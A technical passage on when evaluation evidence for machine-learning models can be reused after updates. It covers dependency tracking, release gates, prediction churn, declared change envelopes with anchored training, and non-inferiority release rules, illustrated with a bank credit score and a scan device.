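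Ranking results such as the AUC are an exception if the update only recalibrates the scores and keeps their order.

When the bank retrains the credit score each quarter, it changes the parameters and adds new loans to the training data. Its earlier check of the older loans still holds, but it has to check the new ones.

Anisetti and colleagues' scheme fits this way of sorting evidence, because a certifier could issue separate certificates for the training data, the training process and the finished model. A retrained model could then keep its certificate for the training process but need a new one for its behaviour. However, the training-process certificate would provide little evidence of the model's accuracy.

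Behavioural results may be easier to replace than they seem. If three radiologists each spent five minutes on each of 900 test scans, the labels took 225 hours, but they are still as good as before, and a new version might process the same scans in an afternoon. Repeated use of the same test scans causes a different problem, because developers gradually learn what is in them. Results from the hospital are harder to replace, because the maker has to wait while radiologists work with the new version to learn whether they still open flagged scans sooner.

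Some developers release new versions faster than anyone can test them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that this can make a proposed use impractical. That seems right, and a bank that cannot test its scoring model every quarter should retrain it less often.

### Six conditions for a valid record

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla turned this kind of reasoning into rules that software can enforce. In their system, an organisation's policy lists the checks that a release must pass, such as a fairness test or a security scan. For each check it also lists the declared dependencies, the maximum age of a result and the people or programs allowed to sign it. A stored evidence record is valid for a candidate version only if it meets six conditions:

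1. An authorised signer for that check signed it.
2. The policy's rules for that check have not changed since.
3. The context is the same, including the intended use, the deployment setting and the risk level.
4. The record covers exactly the dependencies that the policy declares, and the digital fingerprint of each one matches the candidate's.
5. The record has not expired.
6. The result was a pass.

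Whether an earlier result is still valid depends mostly on the fourth condition. If a fairness test depends on the model, the test data and the test code, retraining changes the model's fingerprint and invalidates the old record. A security scan that depends only on the code remains valid after retraining.

An expiry date is useful even when every fingerprint still matches, because fingerprints cover only what the organisation stores. A hospital can buy new scanners, for example, without altering any of the maker's files. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) uses the term "evidence decay" for when a system no longer merits an earlier claim because its context has changed. It recommends specifying which changes invalidate a claim, which warning signs are sufficient and how much to retest. Without such rules, staff may notice a change but have no agreed response. *R-BED* gives each record a date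 for human review and, optionally, a later date on which the record expires.

Two separate programs apply the policy. A planner selects which checks to rerun, and a gate determines whether to release the candidate. The gate doesn't use the planner's selections and tests only whether every mandatory check has a valid record, so a faulty planner can delay a release or waste computing time but cannot cause an unsafe release by skipping a check.

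Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried nine manipulations on the gate, and it blocked eight. In one manipulation, somebody edited a failed privacy result after it was signed. In another, the model's developers signed their own robustness test. A simpler gate that checked only for signed passes under the current policy blocked three, and a gate that relied on the planner blocked one.

### When reuse gives the same answer as rerunning everything

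The ninth manipulation, which got past all three gates, exploited a gap in the declared dependencies. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla show that reusing valid records leads to the same release decision as rerunning every check if four conditions hold:

1. The declared dependencies of each check include everything that could change its result.
2. Each dependency has a fingerprint, or the policy has an explicit rule for treating two versions of it as equivalent.
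3. A check always gives the same decision on the same inputs, or both approaches apply the same statistical decision rule.
4. The gate enforces the rules for valid records.

The proof has two cases: mandatory checks without a valid record and those with one. Both approaches run the checks without a valid record. For a check with a valid record, every declared input is unchanged, and by the first condition nothing else affects the check. By the third condition, a rerun would therefore reach the same decision, so the gate receives the same set of decisions either way.

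If the first condition fails, the argument does not hold. Suppose the bank's fairness test compares approval rates for borrowers under 25 with those for everyone else, and the age groups are defined in a separate file that nobody has declared as a dependency. A colleague changes "under 25" to "under 30" in that file, which would alter the result, but every declared fingerprint still matches and the old record meets all six conditions. A gate cannot catch this error by comparing declared fingerprints, because the undeclared file has no fingerprint to compare.

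The second condition is difficult to meet when part of the system belongs to a supplier. The language model that sorts bank-statement entries runs on its supplier's computers, so the bank cannot take a fingerprint of the model's parameters. The model's name is a poor substitute, since Facchini's audit found signs that a model's behaviour had changed under the same dated name. The bank could instead send the model the same 1,000 statement entries every week and compare the categories it assigns. A difference would show that something had changed, but a change could also leave those 1,000 answers the same.

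The equivalence rules in the second condition also need care. A rule can safely ignore spacing in a settings file, but one that treats two sets of parameters as equivalent because their overall accuracy is similar would assume what the test was supposed to establish. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla require the policy to include such rules, where a reviewer can examine them.

### Undeclared dependencies in 714 projects

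To find out how often developers' declarations are incomplete, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC). This tool divides model building into steps, such as preparing data, training and evaluation. Developers list the inputs of each step, and the tool reruns a step only if a listed input has changed.

The researchers replayed 38,083 commits (saved changes) from 714 projects. For each step, they traced which of the project's own code files the step's program imports and which settings files it names. They then looked for stale reuse, where the tool would keep an old result even though one of those files had changed in a relevant way. They ignored edits that changed only comments or formatting.

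| Rule for rerunning steps | Step runs avoided | Commits with stale reuse | The same, counting changes to installed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rerun when a declared input changes | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Also count imported code as declared | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also count installed software as declared | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything when an undeclared code, settings or software file changes | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

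Developers' declarations avoided most of the work, but they led to stale reuse at least once in 31% of the projects. Declaring imported code as well reduced the number of affected commits by nearly 90% and required only slightly more computing. A program can find the imports, so there is little reason to rely on developers to list them. The figures in the last column are less certain, because a new version of a software library may or may not affect a given result.

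Evaluation steps were the most prone to stale reuse, making up 15% of all steps in the replay but 29% of the stale reuses. The error is most serious here because these steps produce the scores that a validator or notified body would read.

These rates may not apply to banks or device makers. Many public projects are coursework or hobbies, and a commit is not a release. Companies may declare dependencies more carefully or less carefully. The tracing method also misses some dependencies, such as files whose names the program computes as it runs, so the true rates for these projects are probably higher.

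Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also examined 40 of the stale reuses by hand. They found a real undeclared dependency in 36, and their tracing method was wrong in the other four. Most of the 36 changes were harmless, such as a new function that nothing used yet. In 14 cases the change could plausibly have altered the output, for example by switching a text-cleaning step back on. If the same share, 35%, of all the stale reuses could have altered the output, those reuses affected about 1.2% of commits.

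Rerunning the steps would give the strongest evidence, but this rarely worked. The researchers tried 40 cases, and 32 failed because of problems such as missing files, missing software or errors in the code. Four gave different outputs in two runs of the same version, which breaches the third condition for safe reuse unless the check allows for random variation. In another case, the step ran before the change but crashed after it, so reusing the earlier result would have approved a step that no longer worked.

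Only three cases allowed a clean comparison, and the output changed in one of them, a project that predicted which customers would leave a company. Its developers had added 13 features to a list in an undeclared settings file, so the tool would have kept a training table that lacked them. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate. The 32 failures are more informative because they suggest that many public projects do not declare enough for others to repeat their results.

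### The Cook County property valuations

One of the 714 projects belongs to the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which publishes the code for a model that produces initial home values. Until August 2024, the office declared the data and settings for each step but not the scripts that ran it.

In January 2024 a developer corrected one line in the evaluation script. According to Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, the old line capped the estimated values at 1, when it should have raised anything below 1 up to 1. On that description, an estimate of $250,000 would have counted as 1 in the statistics that measure how uniform the valuations are and whether cheaper homes are valued as fairly as expensive ones. Because the script was not a declared dependency, the tool would have kept the statistics calculated with the faulty line.

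The researchers found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024. The office then declared its scripts, and the researchers found none in the next 141 commits. This supports their method, since the office's repair removed the problem they had detected. But they worked from the project's history, so the case does not establish that the office relied on wrong statistics, as staff may have forced the evaluation to run again.

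The error was also in the test rather than the model. The home valuations could have stayed the same while the evidence about their fairness changed completely. A bank that checks only whether its credit score has changed would miss this kind of error.

### Rerunning a sample of reused checks

Organisations can look for undeclared dependencies by rerunning some checks that they would otherwise reuse and comparing the results. If an organisation reruns a randomly chosen share ρ of its reused checks at each release, the probability of missing a fault that is present in n releases is

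(1 − ρ)ⁿ

With ρ = 10% and n = 20, the probability of having missed the fault is 0.9^20, or about 12%. But for a score that the bank retrains every quarter, 20 releases take five years. After one year, the probability is still 0.9^4, or about 66%. To reduce it to 12% within a year, the bank would have to rerun about 41% of its reused checks at each release.

The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes the fault. If a rerun gives a visibly different result only 35% of the time, as the audit of the 40 cases might suggest, the probability of missing the fault through 20 releases is (1 − 0.1 × 0.35)^20, or about 49%.

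How an organisation responds to a fault matters more than the sampling rate. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated the 10% rule on the histories of the 714 projects, assuming that every rerun of a stale step exposed the problem. When developers declared only the dependency they had just discovered, commits with stale reuse fell by 22%. When the first discovery led them to declare all imported code, these commits fell by 55%. Declaring all imported code from the start would have reduced them by 87%. Most teams should therefore declare imported code automatically and use sampling to find whatever the automatic declaration misses.

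### How certifiers of conventional software reuse evidence

Certifiers have long had to decide how much old evidence to accept for a new version of ordinary software. Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 18 people for *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), all of whom had worked with Common Criteria or with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. The interviewees included developers, evaluators and officials who oversee evaluators.

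Under both standards, the developer documents each change and analyses what it might affect. Evaluators do not reassess parts of the product that the developer did not change. Regression tests, which developers repeat after each change to see whether anything has stopped working, help identify the affected parts. Interviewees expected complete recertification after a major change.

Between these extremes, the vendor and the evaluator negotiate. They consider how extensive the changes are and how long ago the evaluation took place, and Ferreira and colleagues report that trust between the two sides is important. Negotiation lets an experienced evaluator use judgement that would be difficult to write into a rule, but it is also open to pressure. Vendors choose their own testing laboratories under Common Criteria, and critics say that some vendors look for an easy evaluation. A laboratory that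 accepts more old evidence can offer a cheaper and faster evaluation.

The rule about unmodified parts applies only partly to machine learning. If a programmer leaves a product's login screen unchanged, an evaluator can usually argue that it works as before. Retraining a neural network generally changes parameters throughout the model, so nobody can identify the part that handles scans of children and say that it is unchanged. The rule still applies to the software around the model, such as the code that delivers alerts.

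Certifiers' practice also shows that any method based on tracking changes can miss problems discovered after a product passes, because the product itself hasn't changed. For example, researchers sometimes discover serious flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A vendor whose certified product contains an affected version does not have to recertify it, which Ferreira and colleagues call alarming. Under Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's conditions, the old record could also remain valid until it expired, although their planner can rerun a check in response to an outside event. The bank should have a similar rule for withdrawing a result when staff discover that its test was flawed.

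Slow evaluation was a common complaint. A Common Criteria evaluation took about a year on average, while one interviewee described software that developers rebuild daily or even hourly. If an evaluation took a year, the bank would retrain its credit-scoring model four times before the evaluation of one version was complete.

### Matching the old conditions to the new ones

In practice, an assessor often receives evidence without a complete list of dependencies, perhaps from a supplier or an earlier assessment with a different purpose. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a way to judge it. They developed the framework with staff from AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA for AI agents in drug development, which plan and carry out tasks such as ranking hospitals for a clinical trial. An assessor considers four things before accepting existing evidence:

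- **Scope.** The earlier evaluation should have covered a similar use, with similar consequences.
- **Configuration.** The model, data sources, tools and permissions should correspond to those of the system under assessment.
- **Time.** Later changes should not have altered the conditions under which the evidence arose.
- **Claim.** The evidence should support the specific statement for which the assessor needs it.

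Suppose a vendor tested a credit score on applicants for credit cards, and a bank wants to use the same version for car loans. Car loans are outside the scope of the test evidence, because people borrow different amounts for different reasons when they buy a car, and the lender can repossess it. A check based on fingerprints of the model and code would miss this problem because the configuration is identical. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's system would catch it only if the bank had recorded the intended use as part of the context.

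Burugupalli and colleagues also ask assessors to record the reasoning behind each decision. The record should specify the configuration and assumptions the decision applies to, any unfavourable results, and the changes or discoveries that would reopen the decision. If one of these occurs, the assessor keeps the old record as history and writes a new one. For the scan device, the record might state that approval depends on a radiologist reading every unflagged scan the same day. If a hospital stopped this practice, it would need a new decision, even if the device stayed the same.

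The framework's main weakness is that it requires the old and new conditions to be "sufficiently aligned" without defining a threshold. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether a test on one make of scanner covers another. Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that their four worked examples do not establish how well the framework performs, and they plan a trial of 12 to 18 months. They also suggest making known changes to a system and asking assessors to re-evaluate it without telling them which changes should matter. This would be a good test because it could reveal both assessors who overlook important changes and those who demand new evidence after trivial ones.

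### "Similarly safe or safer" general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers rely on an earlier assessment after the model has changed. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission says its part on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. These providers have to assess "systemic risks" such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

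The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows a provider to compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have passed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

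The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider has looked for ways in which the risk could arise and foresees none that differ materially from those of the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
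3. The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other grounds to think it has risen.

The provider of a model with this status need not arrange independent outside evaluations of the risk, give outside evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider also need not update that report every six months. The provider must still send the report to the EU's AI Office and justify the comparison there.

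This approach still requires new measurements when the parameters change, but it lets a quick set of tests stand in for a longer one. It is reasonable for risks that grow with ability. A model that performs worse on biology than its predecessor is unlikely to be more useful to someone making a weapon. The approach would not work for the credit score, because ranking applicants less accurately is itself a problem, and a version that is more accurate overall may still be unfair to a small group.

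The third condition is the weakest because it covers only differences the provider knows about. A provider that looks less carefully will find fewer, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have found the rest. Under the code, providers should leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty, but they decide how wide it is.

The code is stricter when the earlier evidence fails. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another suitable one or complete the work it skipped. To follow this rule, a provider has to know which later models relied on which earlier assessment. The bank needs the same information about its credit score. If it discovers in 2028 that its 2026 check of the loan data was faulty, it should be able to list every later version it approved based on that check.

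## How far an update changes behaviour outside its purpose

Suppose the maker retrains the scan device to read scans from type C scanners, and the new version is exactly as accurate on the older scanners as its predecessor. Results could still change for hospitals with the older scanners, because accuracy is an average and two versions with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. The new version may miss haemorrhages that the old one would have found.

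### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose both versions read the same 1,000 scans, with these results:

| | Type C scanners | Older scanners | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 160 | 700 | 860 |
| Incumbent right, candidate wrong | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Incumbent wrong, candidate right | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| Both versions wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

On the older scanners, each version is right about 740 of the 800 scans, or 92.5%. Yet they disagree on 80 scans, because the candidate corrects 40 of the incumbent's mistakes and makes 40 new ones. Researchers measure such differences in several ways:

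- **Prediction churn** is the share of cases on which two versions decide differently, here 110 of 1,000, or 11%.
- A **negative flip** is a case that the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong. The 45 negative flips are 4.5% of all scans, or 5.0% of the 905 that the incumbent got right. Both percentages appear in the literature as the "negative flip rate".
- An **out-of-scope change** is a decision that differs outside the region the update was meant to affect. If the maker declared only type C scans, 80 of the other 800 decisions changed, or 10%.

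Accuracy only loosely limits churn, the share of cases on which two models' predictions differ. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), one model is right 90% of the time and its successor 91%. The two differ on 1% of cases if the successor makes no new mistakes, and on 19% if they never make a mistake on the same case. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, since at least one model must be wrong wherever they differ. Below that limit, churn has to be measured separately from accuracy.

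Because of churn, an applicant's result from the bank's credit score may depend on the date. The bank might refuse someone in March but accept them in April, after the quarterly retraining, even though their income is the same and the score is no more accurate overall. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses this as a problem of justification, because an applicant may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

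### Early work on compatibility and underspecification

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied how a model's new mistakes affect the people who use it. They paid online workers to sort boxes as defective or sound with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting good advice and lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice, so they could make money only by learning when the program was wrong, such as on blue squares. Halfway through, some workers received a version that was right 85% of the time. They did worse than workers who kept the old version if the new one made new kinds of mistake, and better if it made no new mistakes. The task was artificial, but a radiologist who has learned when to rely on the scan device could have the same difficulty after an update.

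Bansal and colleagues also defined a compatibility score, the share of cases the incumbent gets right that the candidate also gets right. They trained a credit-risk model on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Its AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 66%. Quarterly retraining changes the data much less, so the bank's score should be higher.

A new version can behave differently even if the developer changes nothing. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models with about the same test score (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The data don't determine which of these models the developer gets, so the outcome can depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set the initial parameters.

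To demonstrate this, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in those random numbers. All 50 were right on about 75.9% of ordinary test photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but pairs of them disagreed on 16% of the photos on average. The standard deviation of their accuracy was over 20 times as large on heavily pixelated copies. They also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of these were calibrated almost identically on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly differently on a fifth type that neither had seen. The models' AUCs also varied more on the fifth type than its small sample of 287 photographs would easily explain.

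A successful stress test of one version, such as a test on an unfamiliar scanner, is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the same process produced both. The bank's logistic formula is less exposed to this problem because the same loans normally give one best set of parameters, unless two inputs carry almost the same information. New loans still change the parameters every quarter.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) proposed focal distillation to reduce negative flips. The method penalises a candidate during training for departing from the incumbent's outputs, particularly on examples the incumbent got right. When they retrained one image classifier with a new random start, 6.4% of test photos were negative flips. Focal distillation cut this to 2.4%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving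 Training* (2025) deals with updates that add new categories, where protecting the old ones can leave the model worse at the new ones.

Negative flips are also common in commercial and public releases of language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of several openly available models. Llama 3.1 scored only 0.6 percentage points lower than Llama 3 on a hard multiple-choice test, but it gave wrong answers to 29.1% of the questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. Llama 3 had answered only about a third of the questions correctly, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Qwen2.5 solved most of the school-level mathematics problems it was given, and its successor failed on only 2.6% of the ones it had solved.

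Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that a company could use to send risky questions back to the old version. No sign worked for every task and update. Sending back a tenth of the questions clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three cases they examined.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found a similar loss in models that grade search results. A newer version of Gemini was better overall but wrong on 5.7% of the cases that its predecessor had graded correctly. The same could happen to the bank when a supplier replaces the language model that sorts bank-statement entries.

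### Declared change envelopes

Churn and negative flips don't distinguish intended changes from unintended ones. This limits the method in *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) for approving updates without labels. If two versions disagree on a share ρ of cases, their accuracies can differ by at most ρ, so a company can approve an update once it has shown that ρ is small. In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. But an update meant to change decisions may fail however well it works. The scan device's 30 changed decisions on type C scans are already 3% of all its decisions, so the update would exceed a 2% limit even if it changed no decisions on the older scanners.

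Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, apply the limit only outside a region that the developer has declared, which they call a declared change envelope. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Before training, the developer defines the region E. The definition can be a rule, a description in words that a fixed model applies, or a score with a cut-off. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of it.
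2. The developer trains the candidate.
3. The incumbent and the candidate both process a sample of ordinary incoming cases. Nobody needs to know the correct answers.
4. The developer counts the decisions that differ outside E.

Let Δ(x) be 1 if the two versions decide differently on case x and 0 if they agree. The main quantities are

m = P(x ∈ E), λ = P(Δ = 1 | x ∉ E), κ = P(x ∈ E | Δ = 1)

Here m is the share of all cases that the developer declared, λ is the rate of out-of-scope change ("leakage" in the paper), and κ is the share of changed decisions that fall inside the declared region. For the scan device above, m is 20%, λ is 10% and κ is 30/110, or 27%.

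The developer must fix the region before training, because otherwise it could draw the boundary around whatever had changed and report a λ of zero. It must also report m, because declaring every possible input always gives a λ of zero. Rules that exempt declared changes from a new assessment depend on the update staying within its declaration, and this count would test whether it did.

The method would suit the bank in one respect, because the count doesn't require knowing who defaulted. But an ordinary quarterly retraining has no narrow target, so the bank would have little to declare. An envelope would be more useful for a specific repair, such as correcting the score for self-employed applicants without changing decisions on everyone else.

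### How many cases the count needs

Suppose the maker wants to show that λ is no more than 5%, accepts a 5% risk of error, and sees no out-of-scope changes. As with the rule of three, the maker needs enough cases to bring 0.95^n below 5%. This first happens at n = 59, so 59 cases are enough if the maker chooses that number in advance and looks at the result once.

Staff often check results as they arrive and stop when the numbers look good, which gives a bad update many chances to pass. Usama and Qadir simulated an update whose true rate was exactly at a 2% limit. When they recalculated a standard bound after every five cases, the update wrongly passed 33% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

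Their own bound stays valid however often staff check it. After t out-of-scope cases with S changes, they calculate for each possible rate p

M(p) = [∫₀¹ q^S (1 − q)^(t−S) dq] / [p^S (1 − p)^(t−S)]

The numerator of M(p) is the probability of the observed sequence averaged over all possible rates q, and the denominator is its probability if the rate is p. M(p) starts at 1, and if p is the true rate, its expected value stays at 1. Because M(p) is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The maker can therefore reject a rate p as soon as M(p) reaches 20, and the upper bound on λ is the highest rate not yet rejected.

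With no changes, the integral equals 1/(t + 1), and the maker can reject a rate of 5% when

(t + 1) · 0.95^t ≤ 0.05

The left side is 0.0503 after 157 cases and 0.0481 after 158, so the continuously monitored bound needs 158 cases, 99 more than the fixed test. Many of the extra cases are needed because the bound allows for every possible tolerance at once. Usama and Qadir also give a test for a single tolerance, fixed in advance, which needs at most 72 cases here and still allows continuous checking.

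The number of cases needed rises quickly if some decisions change. At a 2% tolerance, the main bound requires 451 cases if no decisions change, but typically about 2,340 if the true rate of change is 1%. Even that many may be practical for the scan device, because no radiologist has to label the scans. The cases must be a random sample of those the device will see, and the maker must not have used them to train or choose the candidate.

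### Narrow updates to language models

Usama and Qadir tested updates to language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. They collected 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven sources and subject areas, and counted a decision as changed when the updated model preferred a different option. The main updates resembled requests a company might make. One trained the model on 2,000 medical questions, another on 2,000 legal questions, and a third taught it a policy of filing science and technology news under business.

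Only about 7% to 36% of the decisions these updates changed were within their declared scope. For the medical and legal updates, accuracy was a poor indicator of how many out-of-scope decisions had changed. After the medical update to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, out-of-scope accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 9.9% of out-of-scope decisions changed. That 9.9% was made up of 7.7% that switched between right and wrong and 2.2% that moved from one wrong answer to another.

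The filing policy had the largest effect outside its purpose, partly because of an accidental pattern in the training data. Business was always option C and science and technology was always option D, so the model learned to prefer C even on questions that had nothing to do with news. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options, out-of-scope change fell from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A scan device could learn a similar accidental rule if all its type C scans came from a hospital with unusually ill patients.

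The subject of an update barely helped predict which other decisions would change. For the medical and legal updates, the incumbent's near-ties between two options were a much better predictor. A short trial run of the training was better still in most cases. But to keep undeclared changes below 5%, the developer would have had to declare 19% to 40% of all traffic, which would make the declaration much less informative.

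Out-of-scope change was most closely related to how far the update had moved the model's probabilities. Usama and Qadir measured this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p₀(y) · ln(p₀(y)/p₁(y))

where p₀(y) and p₁(y) are the probabilities that the incumbent and the candidate give to answer y. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Usama and Qadir prove that a decision can't change unless D is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the incumbent's two most probable options. If the incumbent gives them 70% and 30%, g is 0.4 and D must reach 0.08.

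Across 256 trained versions, the average divergence on out-of-scope questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the rate at which decisions on those questions changed. Some correlation was inevitable, because a decision can't change unless the probabilities change. A correlation this strong is still useful, because a developer can calculate the divergence without labels and discard poor candidates before formal testing.

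### Training the candidate to keep its other answers

The usual ways of limiting an update's side effects did not work well enough. With the best of nine training settings, the filing policy still changed 12.1% of Qwen's out-of-scope decisions. Yan and colleagues' focal distillation trains the candidate to match the incumbent's answers on the training examples, which are the cases the developer wants to change. It met the 5% limit only when weighted so heavily that the update had little effect. On Qwen, the share of science and technology articles filed under business then rose by 2 percentage points instead of 83.

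Usama and Qadir had more success with anchoring, which applies the penalty to ordinary unlabelled questions instead. The training procedure minimises

error on the new task + β · average D on the unlabelled questions

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers already used similar penalties for other purposes, but this experiment tested whether anchoring could bring out-of-scope change below a fixed limit. With β = 1, the rates were:

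| Model and update | Out-of-scope change, ordinary training | Out-of-scope change, anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 7B, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 7B, filing policy | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 8B, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama 8B, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 8B, filing policy | 30.5% | 2.7% |

The figures for the filing policy overstate the effect of anchoring, because part of the reduction came from removing the preference for option C. Compared with the shuffled version, anchoring still cut out-of-scope change by about three quarters. A stronger penalty reduced the Llama medical figure to 2.5%.

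None of the ordinary updates in the table could be shown to stay within 5%. With a suitable β, anchored versions of all six passed after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled questions. All six also passed after retraining with new random numbers, when tested on 11,951 questions that Usama and Qadir had set aside until the end. Anchoring also worked on the 72-billion-parameter model, where it cut out-of-scope change from the filing policy from about 15% to under 2%. It was unreliable on Mistral, and when training could alter every parameter, it worked only if the adjustments at each step were very small.

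How much anchoring weakened the intended change depended on the size of that change. The filing policy kept nearly all its effect, but Qwen's gain on medical questions fell from 2.8 percentage points to between 1.5 and 2.2. The format of the unlabelled questions also mattered. Multiple-choice questions from other collections worked nearly as well as those from the same pool, while general chat text hardly helped. The maker of the scan device would therefore probably need ordinary head scans from the older scanners for anchoring, and it should have plenty of these scans.

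### Slices, repeated updates and open-ended answers

A certificate of this kind limits where decisions change, so a useful correction outside the declared region counts against the update as much as a new mistake. The developer also needs labelled tests to find out whether the intended change is an improvement. In three of the final tests, anchored updates passed although their small gains on medical questions could have been due to chance.

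The average change can also be low when nearly all decisions in one subgroup have changed. In another experiment, Usama and Qadir trained Qwen to give new answers to 400 factual questions. With anchoring, 5.3% of out-of-scope decisions changed overall, but 89% changed on questions about the same kinds of fact for other people and places. If the scan device's maker is worried about children's scans, it should count changes on those scans separately and set a separate limit for them.

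Over successive updates, the share of decisions outside all the declared regions that differ from the original model's can be as large as the sum of the out-of-scope changes from each update. If the bank allowed 5% at each quarterly update, the limit on the total would reach 100% after 20 updates, or five years, and would no longer guarantee anything. In practice the total may be much smaller. After four successive anchored updates, it was 4.3% on Qwen and 5.8% on Llama, compared with 19.0% and 41.1% after ordinary training.

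The experiments used public test questions, not a company's real traffic, and did not include credit scores or medical images. The bank's closest system to those tested is the language model that sorts bank-statement entries, since it also chooses from a fixed list, but only that model's supplier could apply anchoring.

The method also needs outputs that are stable enough to compare. Computers process questions in batches, and changing the batch size causes tiny rounding differences that can change a close decision. This alone changed 0.7% of the unmodified Qwen model's multiple-choice decisions and 0.9% of Llama's, so neither could pass a limit below about 1%. The differences accumulate in long answers because each word influences the next. On open-ended chat, a different batch size changed the substance of 11% of the unmodified Llama model's responses and 21% of Qwen's, according to another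 language model that compared them, so no update to either model could meet even a 10% limit. Usama and Qadir suggest using software that gives the same result whatever the batch size, or certifying only the change beyond this background variation, but have not yet tested either.

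## Testing that a new version is no worse than the old one

A count of changed decisions doesn't show whether the new decisions are better. On the older scanners, the retrained scan device corrected 40 of the incumbent's mistakes and made 40 new ones, but on a different sample of 800 scans it might have corrected 30 and made 50. The maker therefore needs labelled cases and a rule for deciding when the results are good enough to release the candidate.

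### Three release rules

Let D̂ be the candidate's measured score minus the incumbent's, σ the standard error of that difference, and ε the largest loss the maker will tolerate. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, distinguish three rules. They illustrate them with a bad candidate whose true loss is 0.20, four times the tolerance of 0.05, and a test with a standard error of 0.10. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the chances of releasing this candidate are:

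| Rule | Release the candidate if | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε | 6.7% |
| No detected harm | D̂ + 1.645σ ≥ −ε | 55.8% |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − 1.645σ ≥ −ε | 0.083% |

Under the no-detected-harm rule, the maker releases the candidate unless the test proves that the loss is too large. The measured difference only has to be above −0.2145, which will happen slightly more than half the time because the true difference is −0.20. Under the non-inferiority rule, the maker releases the candidate only if the test proves that the loss is small enough. The measured difference would have to be at least +0.1145, so the candidate would have to look clearly better than the incumbent.

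Under the no-detected-harm rule, a maker is also more likely to release a bad update if it tests poorly. With a quarter as many cases, the standard error would double and the maker would release the same bad candidate 81% of the time, compared with under 1% for non-inferiority. Developers apply the no-detected-harm rule, perhaps without noticing, whenever they report "no significant difference" and release the update. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) calls it invalid to treat two methods as alike because the confidence interval for their difference contains zero. For example, an interval from −6 to +4 points contains zero but is also compatible with a six-point loss.

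Many developers use the point-estimate rule with no tolerance, accepting any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) checked such decisions against separate data in five collections of prediction tasks. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates turned out to be no better than the incumbent. The share was 38% to 64% when the measured gain was half a point or less, and at most 4% when the gain was above two points. One cause was that the same data had been used both to select the candidate and to judge it.

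Sunaryono instead proposes selecting an update on two thirds of the data, testing it on the remaining third, and rotating the thirds. The developer accepts the update only if a lower confidence bound on the gain exceeds a set minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. However, the developer then repeats the selection on all the data, so the released version may differ from every version the procedure tested.

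That procedure suits developers who update a model to raise its score, but the bank retrains because its applicants change, and the maker of the scan device wants to add a scanner type. Both may be satisfied if the new version is no worse than the old one on everything else. A non-inferiority test checks for this.

### Choosing the tolerance

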